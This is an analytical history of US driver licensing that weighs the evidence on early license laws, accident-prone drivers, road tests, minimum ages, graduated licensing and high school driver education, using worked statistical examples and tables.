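Baker's *Protecting Our Highways by Licensing Our Drivers*, published in Arizona Highways in February 1933, gave the results. Baker was an assistant traffic engineer at the Council. Arizona, where his readers lived, took 24 years to add an examination to its license law.

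The study ran from 1916 to 1931 and compared states that examined drivers under a strong central authority with states that had no such law. By the end of 1926, deaths in the license states were 20 percent below the number the Council expected without the laws. The difference grew to 29 percent by the end of 1929 and 31 percent in 1931.

The Council calculated the expected number of deaths by assuming that, without the laws, deaths in the license states would have grown as fast as deaths elsewhere. Suppose a state had 100 road deaths in the year before its law, and deaths in the states without licenses then tripled. The Council would expect 300 deaths in that state. If 207 people died, that was 31 percent fewer than expected.

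This was better than comparing death rates in a single year, because it accounted for some states always having been more dangerous than others. Economists still use the method, now called difference-in-differences. But it works only if deaths in the two groups of states would have grown at the same rate without the laws.

Baker also reported that deaths rose by 6.5 percent in twelve license states from 1929 to 1931, and by 7.3 percent in the whole country. The national figure includes the twelve states, so it understates the difference between them and the rest of the country. If those states had 40 percent of the country's deaths, deaths elsewhere rose by about 7.8 percent, which is still only 1.3 percentage points more over two years. With roughly 12,500 deaths a year in one group and 18,700 in the other, chance would often produce a gap that large.

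Baker put the cost of accidents at $39 a year per driver and the cost of a good license system at 50 cents or less. A 20 percent reduction in accidents would therefore save about $8 per driver, but on his figures licensing would have paid for itself if it prevented only 1.3 percent of accidents.

### What else differed between the states

Many of the early license states were in the urban Northeast, and road deaths were rising much more slowly in cities than in rural areas. The National Conference on Street and Highway Safety's *Guides to Traffic Safety* (1934) repeated the Council's finding, rounded to 30 percent. On the next page it reported that since 1924 deaths had risen by 93 percent in rural areas and by 24 percent in cities.

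That difference alone could make a useless license law look effective. Suppose licensing did nothing, and deaths in every state followed these two trends. If three-quarters of the license states' deaths in 1924 were in cities, and three-quarters of the other states' deaths were in rural areas, deaths would have risen by 41 percent in the license states and 76 percent in the others. By the Council's method, the laws would appear to have reduced deaths by 20 percent. With a 60-40 split, the apparent reduction would be 8 percent. The urban difference could explain a good part of the claimed effect, though probably not all of it.

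Baker knew that license states tended to be urban. He replied that not all of them were, and that gasoline use had grown much more in urban states than in rural ones during 1931, which should have raised deaths in the urban states. But one year of gasoline sales is weak evidence in a fifteen-year comparison. The National Conference on Street and Highway Safety gave a better answer by noting that deaths per car and per gallon of gasoline had also risen much more in the states without licenses. These rates account for growth in driving, but not for the possibility that country driving became more dangerous per mile than city driving.

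The conference suggested that differences in traffic control might explain the rural trend. Nearly every city had made serious efforts to control traffic, but rural roads, except recently in a few states, had no patrols comparable to a well-run city police force. A state that could run a central license department was probably also more likely to have a highway patrol, good accident records and better traffic laws. The Council's comparison counts the effects of all of these as effects of licensing.

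The states also chose whether to adopt licensing, and a legislature worried about road deaths was likely to take other safety measures at the same time. The conference's evidence on cities had the same weakness. The conference reported that 130 cities in a safety contest had cut deaths by 16 percent in 1932, compared with 9 percent nationally, but a city that enters a safety contest is probably already trying to prevent accidents.

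Baker took the growing difference between the two groups as a sign that the benefits of licensing built up over time. This is plausible where a state tested only new drivers, since the share of tested drivers would rise each year. But a gap between urban and rural states would also widen steadily if their traffic deaths were growing at different rates for reasons other than licensing.

The size of the claimed effect is hard to explain by testing alone. In the earlier example of a state that exempted existing drivers, after ten years 45 percent of drivers had passed a test. To cut total deaths by 20 percent, the test would have had to make those drivers about 44 percent less likely to cause a death, assuming they would otherwise have caused 45 percent of deaths.

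Suspension could work faster, because every driver risked it from the first day. Baker emphasized it, writing that Massachusetts suspended or revoked more licenses each year than it had fatal and injury accidents, and that a state that issued licenses without a test and suspended only a handful should expect no improvement. If the Council's effect was real, much of it probably came from taking licenses away.

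### How the adoption dates could settle the question

No modern study appears to have used the Federal Highway Administration's dates for the first license laws and examinations to estimate how these requirements affected deaths. This would be a natural project for an economist because the states adopted the laws at different times over half a century.

The study would compare deaths in each state before and after its law with deaths over the same years in states that had not yet passed one. A simple version is:

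log *D*(*s*, *t*) = *a*(*s*) + *b*(*t*) + *β*(*k*) + *c* · *X*(*s*, *t*) + error

*D* is the number of road deaths in state *s* in year *t*. The term *a* allows for lasting differences between states, and *b* for changes that affected the whole country in a given year, such as safer cars or the Depression. *X* stands for things that changed differently in each state, including gasoline use, the rural share of traffic and the size of the highway patrol. The term *β*(*k*) is the effect of the law *k* years after it passed. If *β*(10) is −0.05, deaths were about 5 percent lower after ten years than they would have been without the law.

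The same equation gives values of *β* for the years before the law, and these values should be close to zero. If deaths in the license states were already growing more slowly before licensing began, something else was responsible. The Council's published results did not include this check.

Eighteen states took more than a decade to add an examination after they began requiring licenses, so a researcher could try to separate the two effects by looking for one change in deaths after the license law and another after the examination. The researcher could also compare drivers by age. Because states waived the examination for existing drivers, it should at first have reduced deaths caused by young drivers and hardly affected those caused by drivers in their fifties, while the threat of suspension should have affected both groups.

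Two practical problems would remain. First, the dates are those of the statutes, and actual testing could start years later, as it did in North Carolina. Such errors would make a real effect look smaller. Second, the effect might be small to begin with. If passing a test made a driver 10 percent less likely to cause a death, total deaths in the waiver example would be 2.6 percent lower after five years and 4.5 percent lower after ten. With only 48 states, a change of that size could easily be too small to distinguish from the effects of other causes of road deaths. A useful estimate may still be possible, since Dee et al. (2005) used differences in adoption dates to estimate that graduated licensing cut deaths at ages 15 to 17 by at least 5.6 percent.

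The nearest modern evidence on licensing people who already drive comes from laws that let undocumented immigrants apply for licenses. California began doing this in 2015 and issued more than 600,000 such licenses in the first year, according to Vice. *How Does Granting Driving Privileges to Undocumented Migrants Affect Traffic Fatalities?* (Lueders and colleagues, 2017) used the number of permits expected in each county to look for effects over the following year. It found no detectable change in crashes per person, and vehicle registrations suggested that nearly all the new license holders had already been driving.

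Vice overstated the case in taking this as evidence that the licensing process does very little. Experienced drivers had less to learn from a beginner's test, and a year is a short time.

Other studies of these laws disagree. *Drivers Licenses for Unauthorized Immigrants and Auto Insurance* (2020) found no relationship between the laws and traffic deaths across the states that had passed them, although collisions rose in California. In *The impact of granting undocumented immigrants driver's licenses on fatal crashes*, Zhao used differences in when states passed the laws to estimate that they raised fatal crashes by nearly 5 percent, or 0.46 per county per year. The increase was larger in states with more undocumented immigrants.

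A license may have made these drivers safer per mile while also encouraging them to drive more, and these totals cannot separate the two effects. The early license laws had the opposite aim, putting a new condition on people who had been free to drive, so even a firm answer about the modern laws would not show whether licensing reduced deaths in the 1920s and 1930s.

### The theory of the accident-prone driver

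Many supporters of testing believed that a small number of accident-prone drivers caused most crashes. If so, a good test could keep them off the road before they hurt anyone, and the rest of the public could drive much as before.

Psychologists tried to build such tests in the 1920s. The Spectator described three by J. A. Snow, a Chicago industrial psychologist, which a cab company had tried on its drivers. One resembled the Army's intelligence tests. Another tested how careful the applicant was by having him rearrange objects in a room according to instructions. In the third, an electrical apparatus staged an alarming "accident", and Snow timed how long the man took to shut off a switch and step on a brake. The company's president was enthusiastic, but the article gave no accident figures. Two Washington researchers, Fred Moss and H. H. Allen, had designed a simpler test to reject people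 with very slow reactions.

Few applicants failed the ordinary license examination permanently, although the rejection rates seemed to confirm that many people were unfit to drive. Massachusetts rejected 21 percent of applicants in the year to December 1923, and Washington, D.C., rejected 26 percent. Baker reported that Massachusetts permanently refused 3 percent or less. The national conference's later figures also showed few permanent failures.

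In any period, a small percentage of drivers have two or more accidents and account for a much larger percentage of all accidents. This would happen even if every driver were equally safe, but people took it as evidence that some drivers were accident-prone.

Take 100,000 drivers who each have an average of 0.2 accidents over some period, with every accident a matter of chance. The number of accidents per driver then follows a Poisson distribution, the standard formula for counting rare, independent events. The chance that a driver has *n* accidents is *e*^(−0.2) × 0.2^*n* / *n*!, which gives these results:

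| Accidents in the period | Drivers | Accidents they account for |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 81,873 | 0 |
| 1 | 16,375 | 16,375 |
| 2 or more | 1,752 | 3,625 |

The 1,752 drivers with two or more accidents make up 1.8 percent of all drivers and account for 18 percent of the accidents. Revoking their licenses would prevent about 350 of the next 20,000 accidents, or 1.8 percent, because those drivers were unlucky and no worse than anyone else. An official looking at these records might expect the revocations to prevent nearly a fifth of accidents.

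### The Connecticut records

The Bureau of Public Roads, the federal highway agency, worked with the Highway Research Board and Connecticut's motor vehicle commissioner to find out how much drivers differ in safety. They compared drivers' actual records with the numbers that chance would produce. *Motor-vehicle traffic conditions in United States* (1938), the Bureau's report to Congress, covered the subject in one of its parts.

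*The Highway Safety Problem*, by Crum, who was director of the Highway Research Board, gave the main results of a study of Connecticut drivers. The researchers took every tenth driver from the 408,000 whose licenses the state renewed in 1932, and kept the 29,531 who held a license throughout 1931 to 1936 and whose accident records they knew. These drivers had 7,082 reported accidents, an average of 0.24 each.

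| Accidents in six years | Actual drivers | Expected if all had the same risk | Expected if risks varied |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 23,881 | 23,234 | 23,881 |
| 1 | 4,503 | 5,572 | 4,512 |
| 2 or more | 1,147 | 725 | 1,138 |

The first two columns of figures are Crum's. More drivers had no accidents, and more had at least two, than would be expected if all drivers had equal risk. The 1,147 repeaters were 4 percent of the drivers and had 36 percent of the accidents. With equal risk, there would have been 725 repeaters, with 21 percent of the accidents. Drivers therefore did differ in risk, but chance alone would have produced more than half of the repeaters' share of accidents.

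The last column comes from a model in which each driver's accidents still happen by chance, but some drivers have a higher average rate than others. The model assumes these rates follow a gamma distribution, which here puts most drivers at low rates and a few at much higher ones. With its two settings chosen to match the average and the number of accident-free drivers, the model predicts the rest of the table almost exactly.

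By the model's estimate, if each driver's underlying accident rate stayed the same, Connecticut's 1,147 repeaters would have had about 760 of the roughly 7,100 accidents in the next six years. Revoking all their licenses would therefore have prevented about 11 percent of accidents, not 36 percent. More than half of the repeaters would have had no accident in those years even if they had kept their licenses.

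Even these figures probably overstate how much drivers differed in care or skill. A salesman who drives 30,000 miles a year will have more accidents than an equally careful man who drives 3,000, and the Connecticut figures don't adjust for mileage. But the sample also left out anyone who lost his license or died before the end of 1936, which may have removed some of the worst drivers.

Crum concluded that accident-prone drivers existed but were few. His generous estimate was that they made up 5 percent of drivers and had 30 percent of accidents, so most accidents would still happen even if the state could keep all of them off the road. He thought that making night driving as safe as day driving would do much more, preventing a third of accidents and almost half of deaths. One lighted New Jersey road had 2.61 accidents per million vehicle-miles at night, while three unlighted stretches of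 another road had between 7.55 and 8.80. The lighted road was also much busier, so lighting may not explain the whole difference.

Later researchers confirmed that drivers differ in their risk of accidents. *The distribution and prediction of driver accident frequencies* (Peck, McBride and Coppin, 1971) found that accidents among a large sample of California drivers did not follow the pattern expected if all drivers had equal risk, and that a driver's record in one period was related to their record in another. *The Statistical Association Between Past and Future Accidents and Violations* (Stewart and Campbell, 1972) found that in North Carolina, past accidents predicted future accidents somewhat better than past violations did. These findings support acting on a driver's record, but not the claim that a few bad drivers cause most crashes.

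### Testing for accident-proneness

A driver's record shows that he is dangerous only after he has had accidents. The psychologists hoped to identify dangerous drivers at the examination, and researchers tested this in Connecticut. They gave about 3,000 drivers with known records two sets of tests, one developed by Lauer at Iowa State College and the other by DeSilva at Harvard. Before the analysis was complete, Crum reported that a driver's results on either whole set did not show whether he was prone to accidents in general. A single test might still have predicted a particular kind of accident.

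The historian Lee Vinsel, whose work Vice quotes, links this research to a dispute within the National Research Council. In the 1920s the Council had paid for studies of accident-prone drivers, but it grew suspicious when some of the psychologists patented their testing instruments and consulted for insurance companies. In the mid-1930s it hired another psychologist, Percy Cobb, to check their claims against Connecticut's records.

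Vinsel writes that the tests matched accident records "only 35 percent of the time" and that Cobb had shown they were worthless for finding accident-prone drivers. The meaning of that figure is unclear. If it was a correlation of 0.35, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one, the tests were a better guide to a driver's accidents than past accidents usually are. Crum's account of the results is clearer, but it was preliminary.

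### Whether test scores predict crashes

By the 1970s, American states had been giving driving examinations for more than sixty years. In the Transportation Research Board's collection *Future Role of Driver Licensing in Highway Safety* (1974), the psychologist Leon Goldstein wrote that licensing's contribution to safety was still "unknown". A typical applicant answered twenty multiple-choice questions, drove around the block and parked. Goldstein doubted that this test did much for someone who had already taken a driving course, and worried that it gave beginners unwarranted confidence.

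Part of the difficulty was that nothing predicted an individual's crashes well. Goldstein reported correlations of 0.10 to 0.20 between the number of accidents drivers had in one three-year period and the number they had in another. The model that fits the Connecticut records implies a correlation of about 0.12. A ten-minute road test is unlikely to predict crashes much better than a driver's own history does.

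A test can still be useful when its results correlate only weakly with crashes. Goldstein pointed out that studies of smoking and lung cancer had found correlations below 0.01, even though smokers in some of them got the disease many times as often as nonsmokers. Suppose 2 percent of drivers see very poorly, and 20 percent of them crash over some period, compared with 10 percent of everyone else. The correlation between poor sight and crashing is less than 0.05, but drivers with poor sight are twice as likely to crash, and a cheap eye test can identify them. Refusing them licenses would prevent about 4 percent of crashes.

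Julian Waller, a public health researcher writing in the same collection, said that the written test revealed almost nothing about how safely a person would drive. He considered the road test more useful, because people who barely passed it crashed somewhat more often than those with high scores. He suggested retesting the low scorers after a year of driving, if the savings from fewer crashes would cover the cost.

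The comparison among people who passed probably understates what a road test can do. The worst applicants fail and don't drive legally, so researchers can't observe how often they would have crashed. Waller thought it reasonable to assume they would have crashed more often than the low scorers who passed. But another contributor, Richard Olsen, noted that virtually every applicant eventually got a license.

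John Kerrick, who had worked in driver licensing for more than forty years, cited an estimate that at least 10 million people were driving without a license on any given day. In one state, 9.6 percent of drivers in fatal accidents had no license. Kerrick also complained that the public would not accept harder tests. Many states had dropped parallel parking from the test, and one legislature had excused drivers aged 60 and over from it.

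Examiners also had a great deal of discretion. According to Kraft's *Driver Control* (1954), applicants in Connecticut failed if they missed more than three of ten written questions, but the road test had no such fixed standard. The inspector marked 31 items on a form and used his own judgment about how serious the errors were and about the applicant's attitude. Two inspectors could reach different decisions about the same drive, which limits how well any score can predict accidents. Standards seem to vary between states too. Vice cites a 2011 federal survey in which failure rates ranged from 4 percent in Idaho to 40 percent in Maine.

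Drivers also don't always drive as safely as they can. Science Serving Society's *Driver Behavior* (1991), a chapter from a book on traffic safety, distinguishes skills such as steering and reacting quickly from choices such as how fast to drive. Holders of racing licenses had higher crash rates on ordinary roads, despite their skill. They may have liked speed more than other people, so this doesn't show that skill is harmful. But an examiner sees applicants on their best behavior, and a driver who keeps to the speed limit during the test may ignore it afterward.

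Research on beginners' tests had not advanced much by 2020, when Georgia licensed new drivers without a road test during the pandemic. Rebecca Weast, a researcher at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, looked for earlier studies to find out what might happen. She told Vice she had found no good ones on whether driving tests made the roads safer.

There is better evidence on testing older drivers when they renew their licenses, because states have changed these rules at different times. The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's *Driver license renewal policies and fatal crash involvement rates of older drivers* found no statistically significant reduction in fatal crashes when states required a knowledge test or a road test at renewal. Drivers aged 85 and over had fewer fatal crashes in states that tested their eyesight, but their rates did not clearly change when a state changed that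 rule, so other differences between the states may explain the gap. Requiring older drivers to renew in person reduced fatal crashes, perhaps because some who were no longer fit to drive gave up their licenses rather than go in to renew them.

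## Minimum ages and graduated licenses

Checking an applicant's age costs a state much less than testing his driving. Some states set a minimum age for drivers before they required any kind of license.

### The first age limits

Pennsylvania introduced the first age requirement for drivers in 1909, according to Smithsonian Magazine, and Jalopnik gives the age as 18. But a digest of the state's 1919 motor law, printed in the Harrisburg Telegraph alongside *Governor Kills Several Bills* (1919), gives the minimum age as 16 for ordinary drivers and 18 for chauffeurs. Either the legislature had lowered the limit within ten years, or the popular figure of 18 comes from a rule about paid drivers. Under the 1919 law, applicants also needed at least five days' driving experience to get a license.

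A 1911 Connecticut act, quoted in *Brock v. Travelers Insurance*, set the licensing age at 18 but let anyone 16 or older drive without a license if a licensed operator accompanied them. Jalopnik is therefore wrong to date the state's decision to let 16-year-olds drive to 1921. The 1921 act kept the licensing age at 18, as *Salt's Textile Mfg. Co. v. Ghent* shows, and restricted unlicensed driving to people being taught by a licensed operator at the time.

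Banks explained the change in the Supreme Court of Connecticut's *Blanos v. Kulesva* (1928). Anna Bradshaw, who had driven for three years without a license, had a collision in a man's car while he sat beside her. Under the 1921 act, he could not recover damages if she was driving illegally. He had given her some advice about handling the car, and the jury decided in his favor. The court held that the trial judge should have told the jury that the exception for learners covered only people learning to drive in order to get a license. In 1927 the legislature limited the learning period to thirty days.

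Other states chose different ages. The State of Maryland's *Session Laws, 1912* (1912) prohibited anyone under 18 from driving a car, with a $10 fine for a first offense. Washington sold licenses for $1 to people over 15, according to the Washington State Legislature's *Session Laws, 1921* (1921). A note in the National Conference on Street and Highway Safety's *Report of the Committee on Uniformity of Laws and Regulations* (1926) summarized the limits for private drivers across the country:

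| Minimum age | States |
|---|---|
| None | 12 |
| 14 | 6 |
| 15 | 8 |
| 16 | 18 |
| Other, from 12 in South Carolina to 18 in Connecticut | 4 |

The last count is the rest of the 48 states. Minimum ages for chauffeurs ranged from 14 to 21. Of the eight states that licensed no drivers at the time, only North Dakota appears on the list of states with no minimum age. The other seven, including Kansas and South Dakota, apparently had an age limit, but a police officer who stopped a young driver could not check the driver's age on a license.

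### The ages in the model act

Hoover's first conference recommended in 1924 that nobody under 16 drive. The model license act of 1926 set the minimum at 16 for operators and 18 for chauffeurs. Drivers of buses, taxis and other vehicles that carried the public had to be 21, but a school bus driver could be 18. *Uniform Highway Laws for Nation Given Approval*, an undated newspaper item, reports that nineteen national organizations endorsed the minimum ages of 16 and 18 at a traffic law conference in Washington.

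Stark admitted that age limits were "necessarily arbitrary", because any limit would exclude some competent drivers and admit some incompetent ones. He noted that some states allowed much younger drivers and that one or two thought 16 too young. He defended the act's ages as a consensus of informed opinion and gave no accident figures by age.

The minimum age of 21 for taxi and bus drivers matched the practice of the leading taxicab companies. The minimum for school bus drivers was three years lower, following a rural custom of having an older pupil drive the bus and pick up the younger ones. Stark argued that country roads had fewer and simpler hazards, but the conference's own figures on the rapid growth of rural road deaths soon cast doubt on this. Custom explains the lower age better than danger does, since a school bus could be full of children while a taxi might carry one adult.

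The minimum of 16 also applied to visitors, so a 14-year-old licensed in his own state could not drive in a state that had adopted the act. Nobody under 16 could get an instruction permit either. The code required learners to drive with a licensed adult, though Jalopnik writes that this rule applied to all 16-year-olds. A 16-year-old who had passed the examination could drive unsupervised the same day, at any hour and with a car full of friends.

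### The parent's signature

An applicant of 16 or 17 needed an adult's signature. The father had to sign if he was alive and had custody. Otherwise, the mother or guardian with custody had to sign. An employer could sign only for a minor who had no father, mother or guardian.

Stark explained that the signature had three purposes. A parent who thought a child was not ready could stop the license by refusing to sign. By signing, the parent vouched for the child's age, for which the licensing office might have no other proof, and became liable for the child's driving.

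Under the act, if the minor drove negligently and hurt someone before turning 18, the law treated the negligence as the signer's too. The two were jointly and severally liable, so the victim could collect the full amount from the signer, which was important because few 16-year-olds could pay damages. The victim could also collect the full amount from the minor. An owner who knowingly let a minor under 18 drive his car was liable in the same way, whether or not he had signed anything. New York, Michigan and Iowa had already gone further and made owners liable for anyone who drove with their permission.

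The person who signed knew the applicant well and would have to pay damages if he drove carelessly, whereas an examiner saw him for a few minutes and lost nothing by passing him. But the threat of a lawsuit meant little to a parent with no property, and an employer who signed for an orphan might have wanted him on the road as soon as possible.

### Lower ages in farm states

Farm families wanted their children to be able to drive to school and do farm work, and some states, including Iowa in 1931, set lower age limits than the model act. South Dakota still licensed 14-year-olds when it began examining drivers in 1959, according to Jalopnik, and 14-year-olds there can still get a learner's permit. Traffic Safety Store's *Drivers License Age Requirements by State*, a retailer's guide, lists Alaska, Arkansas, Iowa, Kansas and North Dakota as other states with permits at 14. Most of the states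 it lists with a minimum permit age of 16 are in the Northeast.

Even New Jersey, where the usual minimum age is 17, lets 16-year-olds who pass an examination get a license limited to agricultural driving (New Jersey Revised Statutes, *License to persons 16 years of age to drive motor vehicles*, 2009).

The case for these exceptions is that a farm child may have nobody else to drive him and will meet little traffic on the way. Neither circumstance makes him a better driver. Light traffic reduces the chance of hitting another car, but not the chance that a beginner will run off the road.

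### Graduated licensing

For most of the twentieth century, new drivers went straight from a learner's permit to full privileges. Graduated licensing adds a stage between the two. Florida introduced the first such program in July 1996, according to *Graduated driver licensing and teen traffic fatalities* (Dee, Grabowski and Morrisey, 2005). Three states followed in 1997, six in 1998 and eleven in 1999. By the end of 2002, 38 states had one, and the rest later adopted some form of graduated licensing.

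The details vary, but a typical program has these stages:

| Stage | What the new driver may do | How it ends |
|---|---|---|
| Learner | Drive only with a licensed driver over 21 | At least six months and 30 to 60 hours of supervised driving |
| Intermediate | Drive alone by day and in the early evening, with no more than one or two passengers | A set period or age |
| Full | Drive without special limits | |

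*Connecticut’s Teen Driver’s License and Insurance Requirements* gives an example of the middle stage. Drivers under 18 may not drive between 11 p.m. and 5 a.m. except for work, school or religious reasons. For the first six months, they may carry only instructors, parents and immediate family. An officer who catches a driver breaking these rules immediately takes the license for 48 hours. Connecticut's 1911 law similarly allowed accompanied driving at 16 and a license at 18.

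Young drivers usually get full privileges through time and a clean record instead of a harder test. According to GHSA's *Teen and Novice Drivers*, a driver in Pennsylvania can get them at 17 after completing a driver education course and going twelve months without a crash or conviction. Other drivers there have to wait until 18.

Dee and colleagues pointed out that these rules are hard to enforce. A police officer can't easily tell a 17-year-old driver from an 18-year-old, and nobody checks whether a family's log of supervised hours is true, so much of the enforcement falls to parents.

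### Deaths at the legal driving age

*Teenage Driving, Mortality, and Risky Behaviors* (Huh and Reif, 2020) provides the best evidence on how dangerous the first months of driving are. Huh and Reif used death certificates for about 500,000 teenagers who died between 1983 and 2014 to compare deaths just below and just above the minimum age for taking the driving test in each state. Teenagers a month apart in age are otherwise nearly alike, so a sudden jump in deaths at that age is very likely due to driving. Economists call this method a regression discontinuity design.

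Motor vehicle deaths rose at the cutoff by 4.92 per 100,000 teenagers a year, an increase of 44 percent (40 percent in the paper's summary). Because 16 is the usual driving age, Huh and Reif considered whether another change at 16, such as being allowed to work or leave school, could explain the rise. They found no change in working or leaving school at the cutoff, and their main results held in states with a different driving age.

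To turn the increase into a risk per mile, they needed to know how much more teenagers drove. A national survey from the mid-1990s suggested that reaching the legal age added 375 miles a year for the average teenager, counting those who did not get a license. The survey's top answer was "over 100" miles a week, and with a higher guess for what those teenagers drove, the figure was 575. The risk is

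deaths per added mile = (jump in deaths per person) / (jump in miles per person)

Huh and Reif estimate 10.1 to 14.5 deaths per 100 million added miles, slightly more than the 9 to 13 I get by dividing the published figures. Their estimates put the risk to a new teenage driver at six to nine times the national average of 1.7. The mileage data cover only two of the study's 32 years, so this multiple is less certain than the increase in deaths. The estimate also leaves out people of other ages whom the new drivers killed.

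Driving had effects beyond crashes. Among girls, deaths from drug overdoses rose by 78 percent at the same age, but the starting rate was so low that this meant less than one extra death per 100,000. Huh and Reif suggest that a car lets teenagers get away from adult supervision.

They calculate that raising the driving age by one year would have saved 282 lives a year, assuming the effect measured right at the legal age lasts for the following twelve months. A higher age would also mean more beginners at 17, so if inexperience causes part of the danger, some of those deaths would happen a year later instead.

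### Deaths before and after the new laws

Several early studies looked at graduated licensing in a single state. Dee and colleagues summarize three of them:

| State | Age of drivers | Measure | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Florida | 15 to 17 | Crash rate | 9% |
| Michigan | 16 | Crash rate | 25% |
| North Carolina | 16 | Fatal crash rate | 57% |

The results for 16-year-olds are larger partly because the laws kept many of them from driving alone. The studies also used different comparison groups. The Florida study used neighboring Alabama, and the other two used older drivers in the same state.

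Dee and colleagues studied graduated licensing in 48 states from 1992 to 2002, using the same difference-in-differences comparison that the National Safety Council had used for the early license laws. They adjusted for population, unemployment, speed limits, and laws on seat belts and drunk driving. As a check, they looked at deaths among people aged 21 to 26, whom the graduated licensing laws did not affect.

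One study found that graduated licensing reduced traffic deaths at ages 15 to 17 by at least 5.6 percent. An average state had 53 such deaths a year, so the laws would save about three lives a year per state, or about 140 if all 48 states had them. That is half as many lives as Huh and Reif estimate would be saved by raising the driving age by a year, although the two studies cover different periods.

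The reduction was larger where the rules were stricter. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety rated a program "good" if it had a learner stage of at least six months and, until 17, either a ban on driving after 10 p.m. or a limit of one teenage passenger. Only seven states met that standard at any time during the study. The larger reduction under stricter rules makes it less likely that something else the states were doing caused the result.

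An earlier national study by Eisenberg found that fatal crashes involving drivers aged 16 to 20 fell by 9.4 percent and all fatal crashes by 4 percent. The second figure looks too high. If the laws affected only young drivers, the two figures could agree only if those drivers were involved in more than 40 percent of all fatal crashes. Something else was probably reducing crashes in the states that adopted the laws, and it may have inflated the first figure too.

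### Whether the danger moves to older teenagers

Graduated licensing could postpone deaths instead of preventing them. If teenagers learn caution mainly from their own close calls, a law that protects them at 16 may leave them to learn it at 18 or 19. Similarly, an earlier study by Dee and Evans found that raising the drinking age to 21 saved lives, but that higher traffic risks at ages 22 to 24 offset some of the gain. Graduated licensing could also prevent deaths at later ages, because months of practice beside a parent could make a person a better driver for years.

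Dee and colleagues found no sign that deaths rose among older teenagers who had gone through graduated licensing, but they acknowledged that their data could not settle the question. Most of the laws dated from 1999 or later, so by 2002 few of the teenagers who had started under them were over 18. The average state had 77 traffic deaths a year at ages 18 to 20, so a rise of only 4 percent would offset the three lives saved among younger teenagers. A rise that small would be hard to detect with so few years of data.

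Huh and Reif, using data through 2014, found that deaths rose slightly at the age when teenagers could get an unrestricted license. They took this as a sign that the restrictions had been saving lives. It also means that some of the danger remained when the restrictions ended.

An increase at 18 could also occur because, where the limits apply only to minors, some teenagers wait until 18 to get a license and then start driving alone at night with no experience. If many do this, the remedy would be to apply the limits to beginners of all ages. The laws still save lives overall unless deaths among older teenagers rise by as much as deaths among younger ones fall.

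### Limiting exposure and testing skill

Passing a road test did not make beginners safe to drive alone. Nearly all the new drivers in Huh and Reif's study had taken a driving course and passed written and road tests, but their deaths rose sharply as soon as they could drive unsupervised. There was no such rise at the age for a learner's permit, when teenagers who had not yet passed a road test began driving with an adult beside them. Learners probably drive fewer miles, which would explain part of the difference.

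Experience seems to have helped more. The risk per added mile fell by about 40 percent during the first year of driving, to between 6.0 and 8.3 deaths per 100 million miles. Beginners can get that experience only by driving, and their early miles are the most dangerous. Graduated licensing lets them do more of their early driving in daylight, with an adult, or without a car full of friends.

The laws may work mainly by keeping teenagers off the road at dangerous times. Dee and colleagues found a reduction in deaths at ages 15 to 17, while the limits were in force. If the extra practice had also made people better drivers, deaths should have fallen after the limits ended. Huh and Reif found a small rise at the age for a full license, which suggests that any such benefit was modest.

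This evidence doesn't show that the driving test is useless. Every state in both studies had one, so neither study could measure how many more beginners would have died without it. Georgia's months without a road test in 2020 are one of the few recent opportunities to measure that effect.

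## High school driver education

Early license laws required some applicants to show they could drive, but did not require lessons. Beginners learned from a relative, a car dealer or a civic group. The Henry Ford's *Driver Education*, an online museum exhibit, includes a YMCA brochure from about 1924 for a program open to men and women. The program taught driving, maintenance and repair, and its first course explained how an engine worked. In the 1930s Amos Neyhart, who did more than anyone else to bring driving lessons into schools, called earlier instruction "sketchy at best" in the newspaper item *High schools will give courses in driving*.

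### Neyhart's course

Neyhart taught industrial engineering at what is now Penn State. On Thanksgiving Day 1931, a drunk driver hit his parked car. The Centre County Historical Society writes that this gave him the idea of teaching people to drive, because he blamed many accidents on a lack of training. Training would not have addressed the drunkenness in this case. According to an obituary on the PAAPAM website, Neyhart also distrusted parents as teachers because he thought they lacked patience and objectivity and passed on their own bad habits.

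The best date for Neyhart's course at State College High School, in Pennsylvania, is 1933, though sources range from 1932 to 1934. Education Week (1990) reported that he began with volunteers and started formal courses in 1933, and in 1968 Neyhart spoke of 35 years of results. Onward State's *History Lesson The National Birth of Driver Education at Penn State* (2014) takes 1932 from his obituary in the New York Times, and his early work with volunteers would explain that date. The U.S. Census Bureau's *US Census Bureau Daily Feature for February 17* gives the spring of 1934, which may refer to the second half of the first school year.

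Other schools had offered driving courses before Neyhart's. Gilbert, Minnesota, had one in 1927, according to the MotorCities National Heritage Area. But Neyhart combined classroom lessons with practice on the road, wrote a textbook in 1934, and spent much of his career training other teachers.

He used his own car, a 1929 Graham-Paige with a second set of brake and clutch controls, and paid the expenses himself until the local Rotary Club took them over in the second year. His curriculum had 45 hours in the classroom, 24 hours watching from inside the car and eight hours at the wheel. The hours in the car would fit four students taking turns, each driving for eight hours while the other three watched. The classroom lessons covered safety, how a car worked and how to look after it.

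A 1938 rating sheet in The Henry Ford's collection shows how an instructor graded a student's driving on a 150-point scale. The instructor added points for each mistake, so a low score was good. Mistakes included braking too hard, failing to adjust the mirrors, getting distracted, clashing the gears and riding the clutch.

The American Automobile Association hired Neyhart in 1936 to work on safety. Its textbook, *Sportsmanlike Driving*, first came out in the 1930s and became the most popular in the country. In 1940 the association published a manual for high school teachers. Schools took up the subject largely because they considered driving part of being a responsible citizen, and the early textbooks strongly emphasized courtesy.

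In January 1938, Neyhart taught a six-day course for Iowa high school teachers (College Eye, *"Cocky" drivers cause of many accidents*, 1938). Later that year he returned to Penn State to set up an Institute of Public Safety. He later estimated that he had trained more than 800 college professors and 20,000 high school teachers to teach driving.

### Why enrollment grew

The enrollment figures for 1947 and 1967 come from *Feasibility Study on Evaluating Driver Education Curriculum* (Williams, Preusser and Ledingham, 2009), written for the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal agency responsible for reducing crashes. The figures for the peak come from NHTSA's report to Congress, *Research Agenda for an Improved Novice Driver Education Program* (Smith, 1994).

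| Period | High schools with a course | Students a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1947 | 3,000 | 200,000 |
| 1967 | Nearly 12,000 | 1,300,000 |
| Peak, late 1960s and early 1970s | Up to 14,000 | Over 2,000,000 |

At the peak, about 70 percent of eligible students took a course. Most courses consisted of 30 hours in the classroom and six at the wheel, as a national conference had recommended in 1949. They were shorter than Neyhart's course but fitted easily into a school timetable.

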